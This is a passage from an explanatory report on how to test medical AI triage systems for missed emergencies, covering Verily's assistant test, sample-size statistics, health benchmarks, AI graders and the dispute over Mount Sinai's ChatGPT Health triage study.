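The case for calling emergency services without consent is strongest when someone describes a plan and says they are carrying it out. Delay could be fatal, and reaching the person matters more than keeping the conversation private. The company would still need an address, and a chatbot that asks for one may frighten the user away. If the chatbot could connect the user directly to a counsellor, the counsellor might find it easier to ask. Clinicians call this kind of transfer a warm handoff, and participants at a March 2026 workshop of AI companies and mental health experts considered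 it a largely unsolved design problem.

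## Designing a test for missed emergencies

Before a medical AI system meets its first patient, its developers need an estimate of how many emergencies it will miss. Verily's Personal Health Assistant, which questions adults about their symptoms and recommends a level of care, makes a good worked example because Patwardhan and colleagues described the whole test and reported that the assistant failed it. Their procedure had six main parts:

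1. Write the cases, with far more emergencies than the assistant would normally meet.
2. Fix the pass marks.
3. Lock the version of the assistant, so that every result belongs to the same product.
4. Let the assistant question a simulated patient about each case.
5. Ask physicians for the right level of care, without showing them the assistant's advice.
6. Count missed emergencies and false alarms separately.

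### Choosing the cases

If 1% of health conversations involve an emergency, a developer would have to search about 40,000 conversations to find 400 emergencies. Verily's team instead used a language model to help write 800 cases, and aimed to make half of them urgent. They turned a book of telephone triage protocols for nurses into templates, then varied each patient's history and circumstances. An independent physician checked 200 of the cases for contradictions and for wording that gave away the answer. The team later removed 26 duplicates and two cases with patients under 18, which left 772.

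Adding emergencies to the test doesn't in itself distort the miss rate, because that rate is calculated only from emergencies, but it inflates precision, the share of patients told to seek immediate care who need it. The assistant told 395 simulated patients to seek immediate care, and 378 of them (96%) needed it. If only 1% of patients had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 17%.

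Cases written from protocols may also be too tidy, because the patients tend to have the symptoms the protocol lists. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

A good set of cases also includes some in which the right response is to ask for more information. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, gave five models 135 partial case histories, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The models should have asked for more information in 37 of these. The best model asked in ten of the 37 and the worst in none. Two models that asked in only three of the 37 still recognised 22 of the 26 urgent cases, so a model can do well on emergencies and still rarely ask for more information when it should.

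The researchers then asked one of the models, Jev, a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information. It now caught 36 of the 37, but it also flagged 54 of the other 98 as needing more information.

### Simulating the patient

In Verily's test, a language model played the patient. It had the full written case but revealed facts only as the assistant asked about them. A case based on the man with "heartburn" would mention the stairs, the sweating and the aching arm, but the simulated patient might open with "I've got heartburn." The physicians read the written case as well as the conversation, so a fact the assistant never asked about could still count against it.

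Simulated patients are usually easier to question than real ones. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two triage tools with different simulated patients. One patient gave direct answers, typically 13 words long, and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. The other could answer only yes or no, so the tool never had to handle an answer like "I'm not sure". This patient said no to any symptom that the medical record didn't mention. It said no 78% of the time, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those answers were real denials.

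Verily had earlier checked that its simulated patients stuck to their written cases. This consistency makes the test repeatable, but a frightened person might contradict themselves or stop replying. The assistant also received a medical history for every patient, including a summary of care in the past year, which many real users wouldn't have. Developers could make the simulation harder by telling some simulated patients to answer vaguely or insist on their own explanation, but they would still need conversations with real people to find out whether it was realistic.

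### Setting the reference standard

Verily's team assigned each case to five physicians with at least eight years' experience, and every case received at least three ratings. The most common answer became the reference standard. Ties generally went to the more urgent level, so a case with two votes for immediate care, two for an appointment and one for self-care counted as urgent.

The physicians often disagreed, and most of the assistant's misses were in the cases that divided them. All the physicians agreed on 312 of the 406 urgent cases, and the assistant missed three of those (1.0%). It missed 25 of the other 94 (27%). Some of those 25 may have been reasonable judgements that most of the physicians rejected. But patients with unclear symptoms are the ones who most need advice, so a developer shouldn't drop such cases to get a cleaner score.

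When the team resolved ties to the less urgent level instead, the assistant missed 22 of 393 urgent cases (5.6%), which was still too many to pass. The choice of physician mattered more. Urgent under-triage ranged from 0% to 16% depending on which reviewer's judgments were used, so the result of a study with a single doctor could have depended heavily on who that doctor was.

A majority vote can also overrule a justified concern. If two physicians want a patient seen immediately and three would offer an appointment, the appointment becomes the reference standard, and an assistant that sends the patient to hospital is counted as over-triaging. Developers could report separately how the system handled every case that at least two physicians considered urgent.

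Heerschap and colleagues used the urgency levels that triage nurses had recorded in hospital as their main measure. They considered using what later happened to each patient, which may look more objective, but decided against it because a patient who gets prompt treatment for a dangerous condition may never need intensive care. The drawback of using the nurses' levels is that the nurses could see the patients and knew their pulse and blood pressure, while the tools had none of this information.

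### Pass marks and results

Verily's team set three limits before the analysis. They found no agreed standard for remote advice to adults, so they based the limit for urgent under-triage partly on guidance for trauma patients. A developer could also base such a limit on the relative harms in the threshold rule.

The assistant passed only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate was below the limit. This is much stricter than comparing the measured rate with the limit. With 406 urgent cases and a limit of 5%, the assistant could miss at most 11 cases, or 2.7%, and still pass.

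| Error | Cases | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent under-triage | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent under-triage | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 15% | Failed |
| Over-triage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | 30% | Passed |

The assistant missed 28 urgent patients, telling 27 to arrange non-urgent care and one to manage the problem at home. "Urgent" here covers patients who needed an urgent care clinic as well as those who needed an emergency department, so not all 28 had a life-threatening problem.

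Verily could remedy this by making the assistant more cautious, since over-triage was well below the 30% limit. The assistant told only 17 of the 40 over-triaged patients to seek immediate care. The other 23 needed only self-care, and it advised them to see a clinician. The developers would need new cases to test the more cautious version, because they could otherwise tune it to the 28 they already know about.

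### What a published failure is worth

Verily paid for the study, and all eight authors were employees who held shares in the company. These ties give little reason to doubt the failures the study reported. They give more reason to suspect that the test was too easy and that the true miss rate is higher than 6.9%, since the complete medical histories and the simulated patient probably made the assistant's work easier.

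The 28 misses were well above the 11 the test allowed. A narrower failure could more easily have been bad luck, because the team estimated beforehand that even an assistant performing as well as they expected had only about a 71% chance of meeting all three limits.

Publishing failed tests also makes a later pass more believable. Suppose a system's true miss rate is exactly 5%. Under Verily's rule, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, but a company that ran ten such tests could have up to a 22% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.975^10). Readers can allow for this only if they know about the failures.

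The result will soon be out of date, however, because the locked version ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, and a different model could do better or worse. The study will remain useful mostly for its method, which another company could copy, and for the two limits that Verily will now find hard to relax without explanation.

### How many emergencies a test needs

A perfect score on a small test proves little. Suppose a system catches all n emergencies in a test, and its true miss rate is p. If the emergencies are independent, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

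(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a system catches every emergency in a test, the upper 95% confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of emergencies tested. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that catches 30 emergencies out of 30 could still be missing about one in ten. With 300 the bound is 1%, and showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 emergencies with no misses, or about 4,700 with one.

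The same arithmetic applies to each kind of emergency. Only 67 of Verily's urgent cases started with chest pain, breathlessness or a similar complaint. Even if the assistant had caught all 67, its true miss rate for that group could have been as high as 4.5%.

A developer might try to reach 3,000 cheaply by taking 30 stories and writing 100 variants of each, with different names, ages and jobs. But a system that recognises a heart attack in a 58-year-old teacher will probably recognise it in a 61-year-old plumber. The extra variants add little evidence about other emergencies. If m is the number of variants of each story and ρ measures how strongly results within a story resemble each other (0 for not at all, 1 for identical), the number of independent cases that the test is worth is roughly

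total cases / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between variants of the same case is 0.5, the 3,000 variants provide about as much information as 59 independent cases. A perfect score would then give an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of missed emergencies, instead of 0.1%.

Real tests show correlations at least this strong. *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark first posted in 2025 and since expanded, has 1,100 items, made up of 100 medical cases and ten variants of each. The correlation between items from the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 items provide only as much information as roughly 116 to 183 independent ones. The researchers allowed for this by calculating their uncertainty from the 100 original cases.

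Variants and repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a system is consistent, but a consistent system isn't necessarily safe. Heerschap and colleagues ran each of 40 cases 20 times. One tool gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the other gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. In a much larger set of cases, the consistent tool under-triaged more than twice as often as the other.

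### Scores that ignore the order of urgency

A test that ignores the order of urgency levels can rate a dangerous system as safe. Gabriel and Olawuyi originally scored models on IyawoBench, their test of fever cases, as safe on an emergency unless they kept the patient at the clinic, so same-day referral counted as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 100% by this standard.

The model recommended same-day referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies, which include meningitis and sepsis, where a few hours can decide whether the patient lives. When the researchers accepted only immediate referral as correct, the model's score fell to 23%. Under the lenient scoring, which also accepted same-day referral, a program that answered "same day" to everyone would score 100% too.

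Setting a penalty for each kind of error doesn't automatically solve the problem. With penalties intended for overcrowded hospitals, the same model ranked first of the three tested. Plain accuracy is no better, because it counts sending a patient with a mild fever to hospital and sending a patient with meningitis home as equal mistakes.

The simplest protection is to publish the full grid of correct and recommended levels, as Patwardhan and colleagues did, so that readers can count the dangerous errors. Some tests also have a rule that no other result can override. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests AI in online consultations, grades differences in urgency with a matrix but rejects any referral that creates a clear safety risk. When a patient needs to be seen in person, it counts the advice "if it doesn't get better, then go" as a failure to refer.

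### What SAFE-Triage, HealthBench and NOHARM measure

A company might quote figures from any of three very different tests as evidence of safety. SAFE-Triage is the framework that Heerschap and colleagues built for triage tools. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, some about emergency referrals. NOHARM tests the advice that AI systems give to doctors.

| Test | What the system receives | What counts as an error | Recent result |
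| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE-Triage (Heerschap and colleagues) | Records of 10,030 emergency department patients | A level less urgent than the nurse's | 13.1% under-triage for one tool, 29.8% for the other |
| HealthBench emergency items (You and colleagues) | 453 conversations | A category that differs from the physicians' majority view | Average F1 of 0.70 to 0.81 for five models |
| NOHARM (*First, do NOHARM*) | 100 consultation cases and their variants | Harmful advice, or the omission of something important | Potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases |

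SAFE-Triage comes closest to measuring missed emergencies. It compared two tools, and the better one was GPT-5.2 with written instructions. The other used a statistical model to set the urgency and asked fixed yes-or-no questions instead of holding an open conversation. The overall rates don't show how the tools did on the sickest patients. Of the patients whom nurses had put at level 1, the most urgent, the GPT-5.2 tool rated 67.1% too low and the statistical tool 85.1%.

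How alarming those figures are depends on the size of the error. The GPT-5.2 tool put nearly all of these patients at level 2, which still means emergency care, and only 1.9% lower. The statistical tool put 45.1% at level 3 or lower. For someone at home, the percentages placed below level 2 are much more informative than the earlier figures. The statistical tool may do even worse on new patients, because the researchers had fitted its model to the same 10,030 records. The test also can't show how well either tool recognises minor problems, since every patient had been ill enough for the hospital to admit them.

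HealthBench normally asks a model to write the next reply in a conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, and the score is the share of available points the reply earns (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). A reply can therefore lose points for failing to mention an ambulance and still earn others for clear language. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend a separate flag for safety-critical errors, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them. They have not yet tested their rubric.

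The September 2026 scores in the table come from a different task. You and colleagues asked the models to sort the conversations into 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 that depended on facts not yet known. The models rarely raised a false alarm, recommending immediate emergency care in at most six of the 134 non-emergencies. They had more trouble with the uncertain conversations, recognising 62% to 86% of them. Choosing a category doesn't show what a model would write to a patient, and the answer format can affect the result. Even a model that caught all 139 emergencies could, by the rule of three, have a miss rate of about 2%.

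OpenAI uses HealthBench to track its progress. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed red flags in replies from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other physicians. The paper doesn't give a separate HealthBench score for emergencies. The newer HealthBench Professional is even less suited to measuring missed emergencies because, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), its 525 cases are questions from clinicians.

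NOHARM's cases come from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, most of them puzzling but not urgent. The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do across the 100 cases and had three physicians rate how appropriate each one was and how much harm could follow from doing it or leaving it out. They then scored 20 language models and four clinical AI tools against these ratings. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

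Missed emergencies are usually omissions too. A reply to the man with "heartburn" can be correct in every sentence and still fail to tell him to call an ambulance. The NOHARM figure may be somewhat too high, since the grader often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Doing nothing had more potential for harm than following the advice of any language model in the test.

### AI models as graders

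Physicians can't read every reply in a test that produces thousands, so developers increasingly use a language model to grade them. How well the model grades depends heavily on the question developers ask it.

In NOHARM, the AI grader only checked whether a written plan included each action on a list. On 1,410 such checks, its agreement with physicians was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78.

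Heerschap and colleagues used a vaguer measure, a score from 1 to 6 on qualities such as clarity and the appropriateness of the recommendation. The AI grader's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with the clinicians' scores. This may be partly because the clinicians gave the better tool close to full marks almost everywhere, which left few differences to detect. The AI grader's scores still ranked the two tools in the same order as the clinicians' scores, so this kind of scoring may be good enough to compare two products but not to identify individual patients whom a product failed.

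Giving the grader a model answer brought its scores closer to the clinicians' scores. For the statistical tool, the correlation on whether the triage recommendation was appropriate rose from 0.31 to 0.73. However, the same clinicians wrote the model answers and gave the scores, so the grader may partly have learned their personal preferences.

An overall mark is especially risky for emergencies. In *CardioBench* (2026), a test of heart care, an AI grader gave replies about managing emergencies an average of 86.8 out of 100, but those replies contained only about 35% of the key points that experts expected. When a plan is fluent, a person or a model can fail to notice that it leaves out a time-critical step.

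Using several graders reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm and used the median score. One model's scores for inaccurate information averaged 0.4 times the panel's average, and another's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average. Using the median limits the influence of either model, but it can't correct an error that three of the five share. One of the five had also written the answers.

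Very rare misses are hard to catch even with a good grader. Suppose a system faces 3,000 emergencies and misses three. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of the good replies will flag about 30 of them, which physicians can check in an afternoon. But if it passes one of the three misses, that reply will be among nearly 3,000 others that nobody plans to read, and a physician who checks 300 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Developers should therefore set the grader to flag any reply to an emergency that doesn't clearly send the patient for immediate help, even though physicians will have more replies to read.

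## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over what it measured

In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, reported that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Headlines repeated the figure, but a team at Macquarie University in Sydney soon argued that much of it came from how the researchers had asked their questions. The dispute matters for other products too, because researchers often question medical AI in much the same way when they test it.

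### How the test worked

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes the full test, which also produced the crisis banner results. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios. As in the banner test, each scenario had one version with findings such as blood results and pulse, and one without. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. Five members of the team entered the resulting 960 prompts between 9 and 11 January, just after the product's launch.

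The prompts looked more like a form than a message from a patient. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information given, explain its answer in no more than 150 words, state its confidence, and choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

Three physicians on the research team used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes, which they called clear cases, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline. The table covers the clear cases.

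| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health told every under-triaged emergency patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It mostly told patients who could stay at home to book an appointment, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

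The results look much better for borderline cases, with 96% of responses in the accepted range, but that range was generous. Where the physicians accepted either care within 24–48 hours or a trip to the emergency department, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. These cases included suspected appendicitis and stomach bleeding, and stricter physicians might have counted some of the answers as missed emergencies. New chest pain on exertion, which is similar to the man's "heartburn", was classed as a clear case for care within 24–48 hours, so sending that patient to hospital would have counted as over-triage.

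### The effect of a reassuring remark

ChatGPT Health changed its advice on 32 of 240 borderline prompts (13.3%) when friends or family had played down the symptoms, and on 8 of 240 (3.3%) when they had not. The researchers reported an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The odds ratio calculated from the raw counts is about 4.5. The published figure differs because it comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette.

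An odds ratio of 11.7 may make the change sound more dangerous than it was. Of the 32 answers that changed with the remark, 30 stayed within the accepted range. Including the eight that changed without it, 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, so the remark seems to have reduced the advice's stability more than its caution. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 patients with the remark and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

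Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect either. But the results are compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, so they don't rule out a bias large enough to matter.

### Where the 52% comes from

Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies. They were two versions each of an asthma attack and of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis, and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). The table, from the study's supplement, shows how many responses rated the urgency too low.

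| Scenario | With test results | Symptoms only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% comes from the first two rows, which show 33 misses in 64 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%), so the average is far from the rate for either condition. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the average to 17% (33 of 192), but that figure is just as arbitrary. The test wasn't designed to estimate the rate among real users, which depends on which emergencies they bring to the chatbot.

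Some coverage overstated the result further. ChatGPT under-triaged in 43 of its 480 responses to clear cases, or 9%, but Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reported that it had under-triaged more than half the cases it was given.

*Nature Medicine* published the study along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. One reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the 16 variants had so little effect on the answers that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". This problem of counting near-copies as independent cases applies fully to the 64 emergency responses.

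### Classic and evolving emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of emergency. A classic emergency already has unmistakable signs, such as the sudden tearing chest pain of an aortic dissection. In an evolving emergency, the patient may not look very ill yet, and the danger comes from how the illness is likely to progress.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast a person can breathe out, was 62% of normal, and the carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then recommended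 seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, often citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

The ketoacidosis patient was 23, had type 1 diabetes, and was thirsty and mildly nauseated. When ChatGPT Health under-triaged this case, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which is an emergency even when mild, but treated the patient's normal potassium or ability to sip water as reassuring. It under-triaged the case only when it had the blood results, which suggests that the normal values among them were falsely reassuring.

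In both cases it identified the danger but treated the absence of a worse sign as a reason for less urgent care. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found similar reasoning in psychiatry. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), assigning all 23 to the 24–48 hour level. They often identified severe deterioration but justified the lower level by the absence of active suicidal intent, violence or another standard marker.

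The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers drew the distinction after seeing the results, and based it on two scenarios of one kind and four of the other. They tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the rest, and acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Ketoacidosis without blood results was also an evolving emergency, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for that patient all 16 times. The asthma case may have been hard for a reason specific to that case, and finding out would require a test with many more evolving emergencies.

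### Objections to the forced letter

The reviewer who questioned the number of cases also doubted that the prompts resembled anything a patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer in its own words. The researchers replied that they had not tested any other wording. They had required the model to answer with a letter so that scoring would be reproducible, and they added this to the paper's limitations.

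They also argued that the error rate in real use was probably no better, because actual patients give less complete information than a vignette does. Incomplete information alone doesn't establish this, since a patient can also answer questions, and a model may give different advice when it can explain what the advice depends on.

Another reviewer thought people in a true emergency would call an ambulance rather than consult a chatbot. Someone who can't breathe probably would, but that is less likely for the patient whose case ChatGPT Health got wrong, who had asthma, could still talk normally and was wondering whether to wait until morning.

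When asked for a confidence score, ChatGPT Health gave an average of 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were correct.

OpenAI also objected to the format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Her claim is about the product's behavior in ordinary conversation, which the Mount Sinai test did not measure.

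### The Macquarie replication

The most detailed examination of the format is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026). They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only one of the 16 variants, in which the patient was a man and the text included no race, reassuring remark or obstacle to care.

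The team gave the models each vignette in four formats. The first was the exact Mount Sinai prompt. The second kept the original description of the patient but removed the instructions on how to answer, so the model could reply freely. For the other two, a language model rewrote each vignette in words a patient might use, keeping all the facts. One of these allowed a free reply, and the other required a single letter. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or made the problem sound more or less urgent.

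The free replies had no letter, so two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded them. They assigned each reply, including their own, to one of the four levels. The table shows the average of their grades.

| Format | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt, letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original description, free reply | 35.4% | 80.6% |
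| Patient's wording, free reply | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

Across all 60 vignettes, the format changed accuracy by less than six points. On the four emergency vignettes, models under-triaged three times as often when they replied freely to the patient's wording as when they were given the original prompt. With the original prompt, every miss came from the asthma vignette without test results. These rates are based on only four vignettes, however many models answered them.

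Instructions can have large effects too. In a further trial, the researchers told models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave an acceptable answer for 90.0% of the vignettes, the best result in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same instruction, fell to 66.7%, from 81% to 87% in the other formats. The team ran this trial only once per case, but it suggests that developers can't assume an instruction that works well for one model will suit another.

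### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

The Mount Sinai scale has no level for being seen the same day, between "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and "go to the ER now". When the models could reply freely about the ketoacidosis patient and were given no blood results, they typically wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them.

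The two grading models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what the patient should do if things changed. They often scored "be seen today" as 24–48 hours, which made the reply an under-triaged emergency. With the patient's wording, every verdict that counted as a miss was 24–48 hours.

This kind of grading can depend heavily on the grader. Of six free replies to the same vignette in its original wording, one grader counted one as emergency advice and the other counted five.

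Of all the free replies to the patients' wording, about 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and about 37% asked the patient at least one question. Conditional advice also appeared in 34 of the 48 replies about the four emergencies. The researchers counted these with keyword searches, so the figures are approximate, but conditional advice was clearly common. A test that ends after one reply treats the start of a conversation as the final decision. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore recommend tests with patient answers scripted in advance, so that the model can ask questions before it gives advice.

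Conditional advice is not always safe, though. A glucose reading above a stated number is a clear trigger, and someone with type 1 diabetes will probably have a meter. "Go if your breathing gets worse" is a much weaker trigger, as is telling the man with "heartburn" to call 911 if it gets worse. A physician checked a sample of 23 replies and rated 20 as safe, including the two from these emergency vignettes. But the physician co-wrote the paper, and the team warns against treating so small a sample as evidence that any model's advice is safe.

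The results may also mean that the models give softer advice in prose, which is what patients read. The models sent the ketoacidosis patient without blood results to the emergency department all 12 times when they were given his wording and asked to answer with a letter. They gave him a plan with conditions when they could answer the same message freely. The grading may instead have made identical advice look worse, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

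### What the replication leaves open

The team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, and most of their results come from one of the 16 variants. They point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency vignettes (25%) on that variant, and argue that this is a fairer comparison with their 17% than 52% is. It is fairer in that both figures come from the same prompts, but the variant makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because it was the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department for asthma without test results.

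The other prompt variants can change the result substantially. In a side test on the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient without blood results to the emergency department in all eight variants with no reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight where friends or family had played down the symptoms. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. The remark had no such effect in ChatGPT Health's clear cases, but a replication that omits it can't detect the problem in any model.

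The researchers have also withdrawn a stronger claim, that natural conversation rescues performance. They had based it on a first study, the only one reported in an earlier version of their paper. In that study, five models triaged 17 scenarios written for the purpose. They chose the right level 70.1% of the time when patients wrote naturally and the models could reply freely, compared with 63.6% under exam-style rules. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in only 10 of 75 runs when they had to choose a letter, but in all 75 when they could reply freely.

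In their second study, which used the Mount Sinai vignettes, free replies to natural messages scored worst, the opposite of what the first study found. The researchers now write that their earlier claim does not hold in general, partly because the first study changed several things at once. They also changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

A companion paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), looked for the source of the effect inside three small open models. Having to choose a letter lowered accuracy in the smallest model and raised it in a larger one from the same family. Linear probes, which Basu and colleagues also used to read a model's internal activity, could separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly while the models processed the vignette, whichever format followed.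 The probes were less accurate at the point where the models chose a letter. The format therefore seems to affect how a model turns its interpretation of a case into an answer more than how it interprets the case, though results from three small models can't establish what happened inside ChatGPT Health.

### Which misses the format does not explain

The Macquarie results are a good reason not to quote 52%, or any rate from a single format, as the share of emergencies a chatbot misses. They do much less to explain the under-triage in emergency vignettes that included test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 18 of 32 responses to those vignettes. With the same prompt, the six models in the replication recommended the emergency department for both patients in all 24 runs.

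OpenEvidence, an assistant for physicians, made no such errors either. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave it the same 960 prompts. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, all in the versions without test results. Reassuring remarks had no detectable effect. It over-triaged 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home. It declined to choose a level for 65 prompts, none of them emergencies. Two of the researchers, Omar and Klang, had also worked on the Mount Sinai study.

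So a capable system can avoid these mistakes even with this prompt. The letter may have made ChatGPT Health's asthma results worse, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the first Macquarie study, but the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues quote also describe the patient as not in obvious respiratory failure and recommend "prompt" evaluation rather than emergency care. The January product probably had a real weakness with this kind of asthma attack. The study's log lists the model behind it as a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, which may be part of the reason.

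The asthma vignette without test results is weaker evidence. It has the same emergency label as the full version but lacks the carbon dioxide reading that did most to justify that label. The six Macquarie models usually rated it below an emergency in every format. Leaving out this vignette would lower ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate from 52% to 38% (18 of 48).

The Macquarie physician disputed the emergency label for both versions of the asthma case. For the full version, the Mount Sinai team has the better argument, because the guidelines they cite support treating raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and a reduced peak flow as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Their three physicians also agreed closely on the triage levels, scoring 0.90 out of a possible 1. That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because all three worked from guidelines that one of them had collected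 for each scenario.

### Changes to ChatGPT since the test

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced the separate health space that Mount Sinai had tested with a feature that works across ordinary conversations. OpenAI said the first version was open to a limited group of users, and that more than 70% of those users' health conversations had taken place outside it. Mount Sinai had said that about 40 million people used the tool each day, but that figure more plausibly describes health questions across all of ChatGPT.

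OpenAI has also replaced the models. It published a report on GPT-5.5 Instant in June and an announcement in July that describes GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest model yet for health. Neither gives results for the Mount Sinai vignettes.

The closest later evidence comes from a different test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. With so few questions, ChatGPT-5.5's true under-triage rate could be between about 3% and 19%. The result also doesn't show whether ChatGPT-5.5 would now send the asthma patient to hospital.

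Checking that would take little effort, because the Mount Sinai team has published all its prompts and five people collected the original 960 responses in three days. The team also plans to test updated versions.

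## Finding missed emergencies once a system is in use

Live use has no answer key, unlike a test before release, and missed emergencies come to light far less often than false alarms. If an assistant needlessly sends the man with "heartburn" to hospital, a doctor examines him, finds acid reflux and can complain about the assistant. If it wrongly recommends an antacid, he stays at home. He might recover without learning that he had a small heart attack, or reach hospital two days later, where nobody asks what he typed. In the company's records, he looks the same as a user whose heartburn went away.

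Many companies couldn't trace a patient whose emergency their system missed. Marecka and colleagues had anonymous logs of 116,890 completed Symptomate sessions, so they couldn't find out what happened to the users afterwards. Noora Health knows who its patients are, but it learns of TRACE's misses only when nurses notice them. Jagga and colleagues write that Noora is setting up a check on the accuracy of nurses' corrections, and that a planned randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service will measure what happens to patients.

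### Checking only the flagged cases

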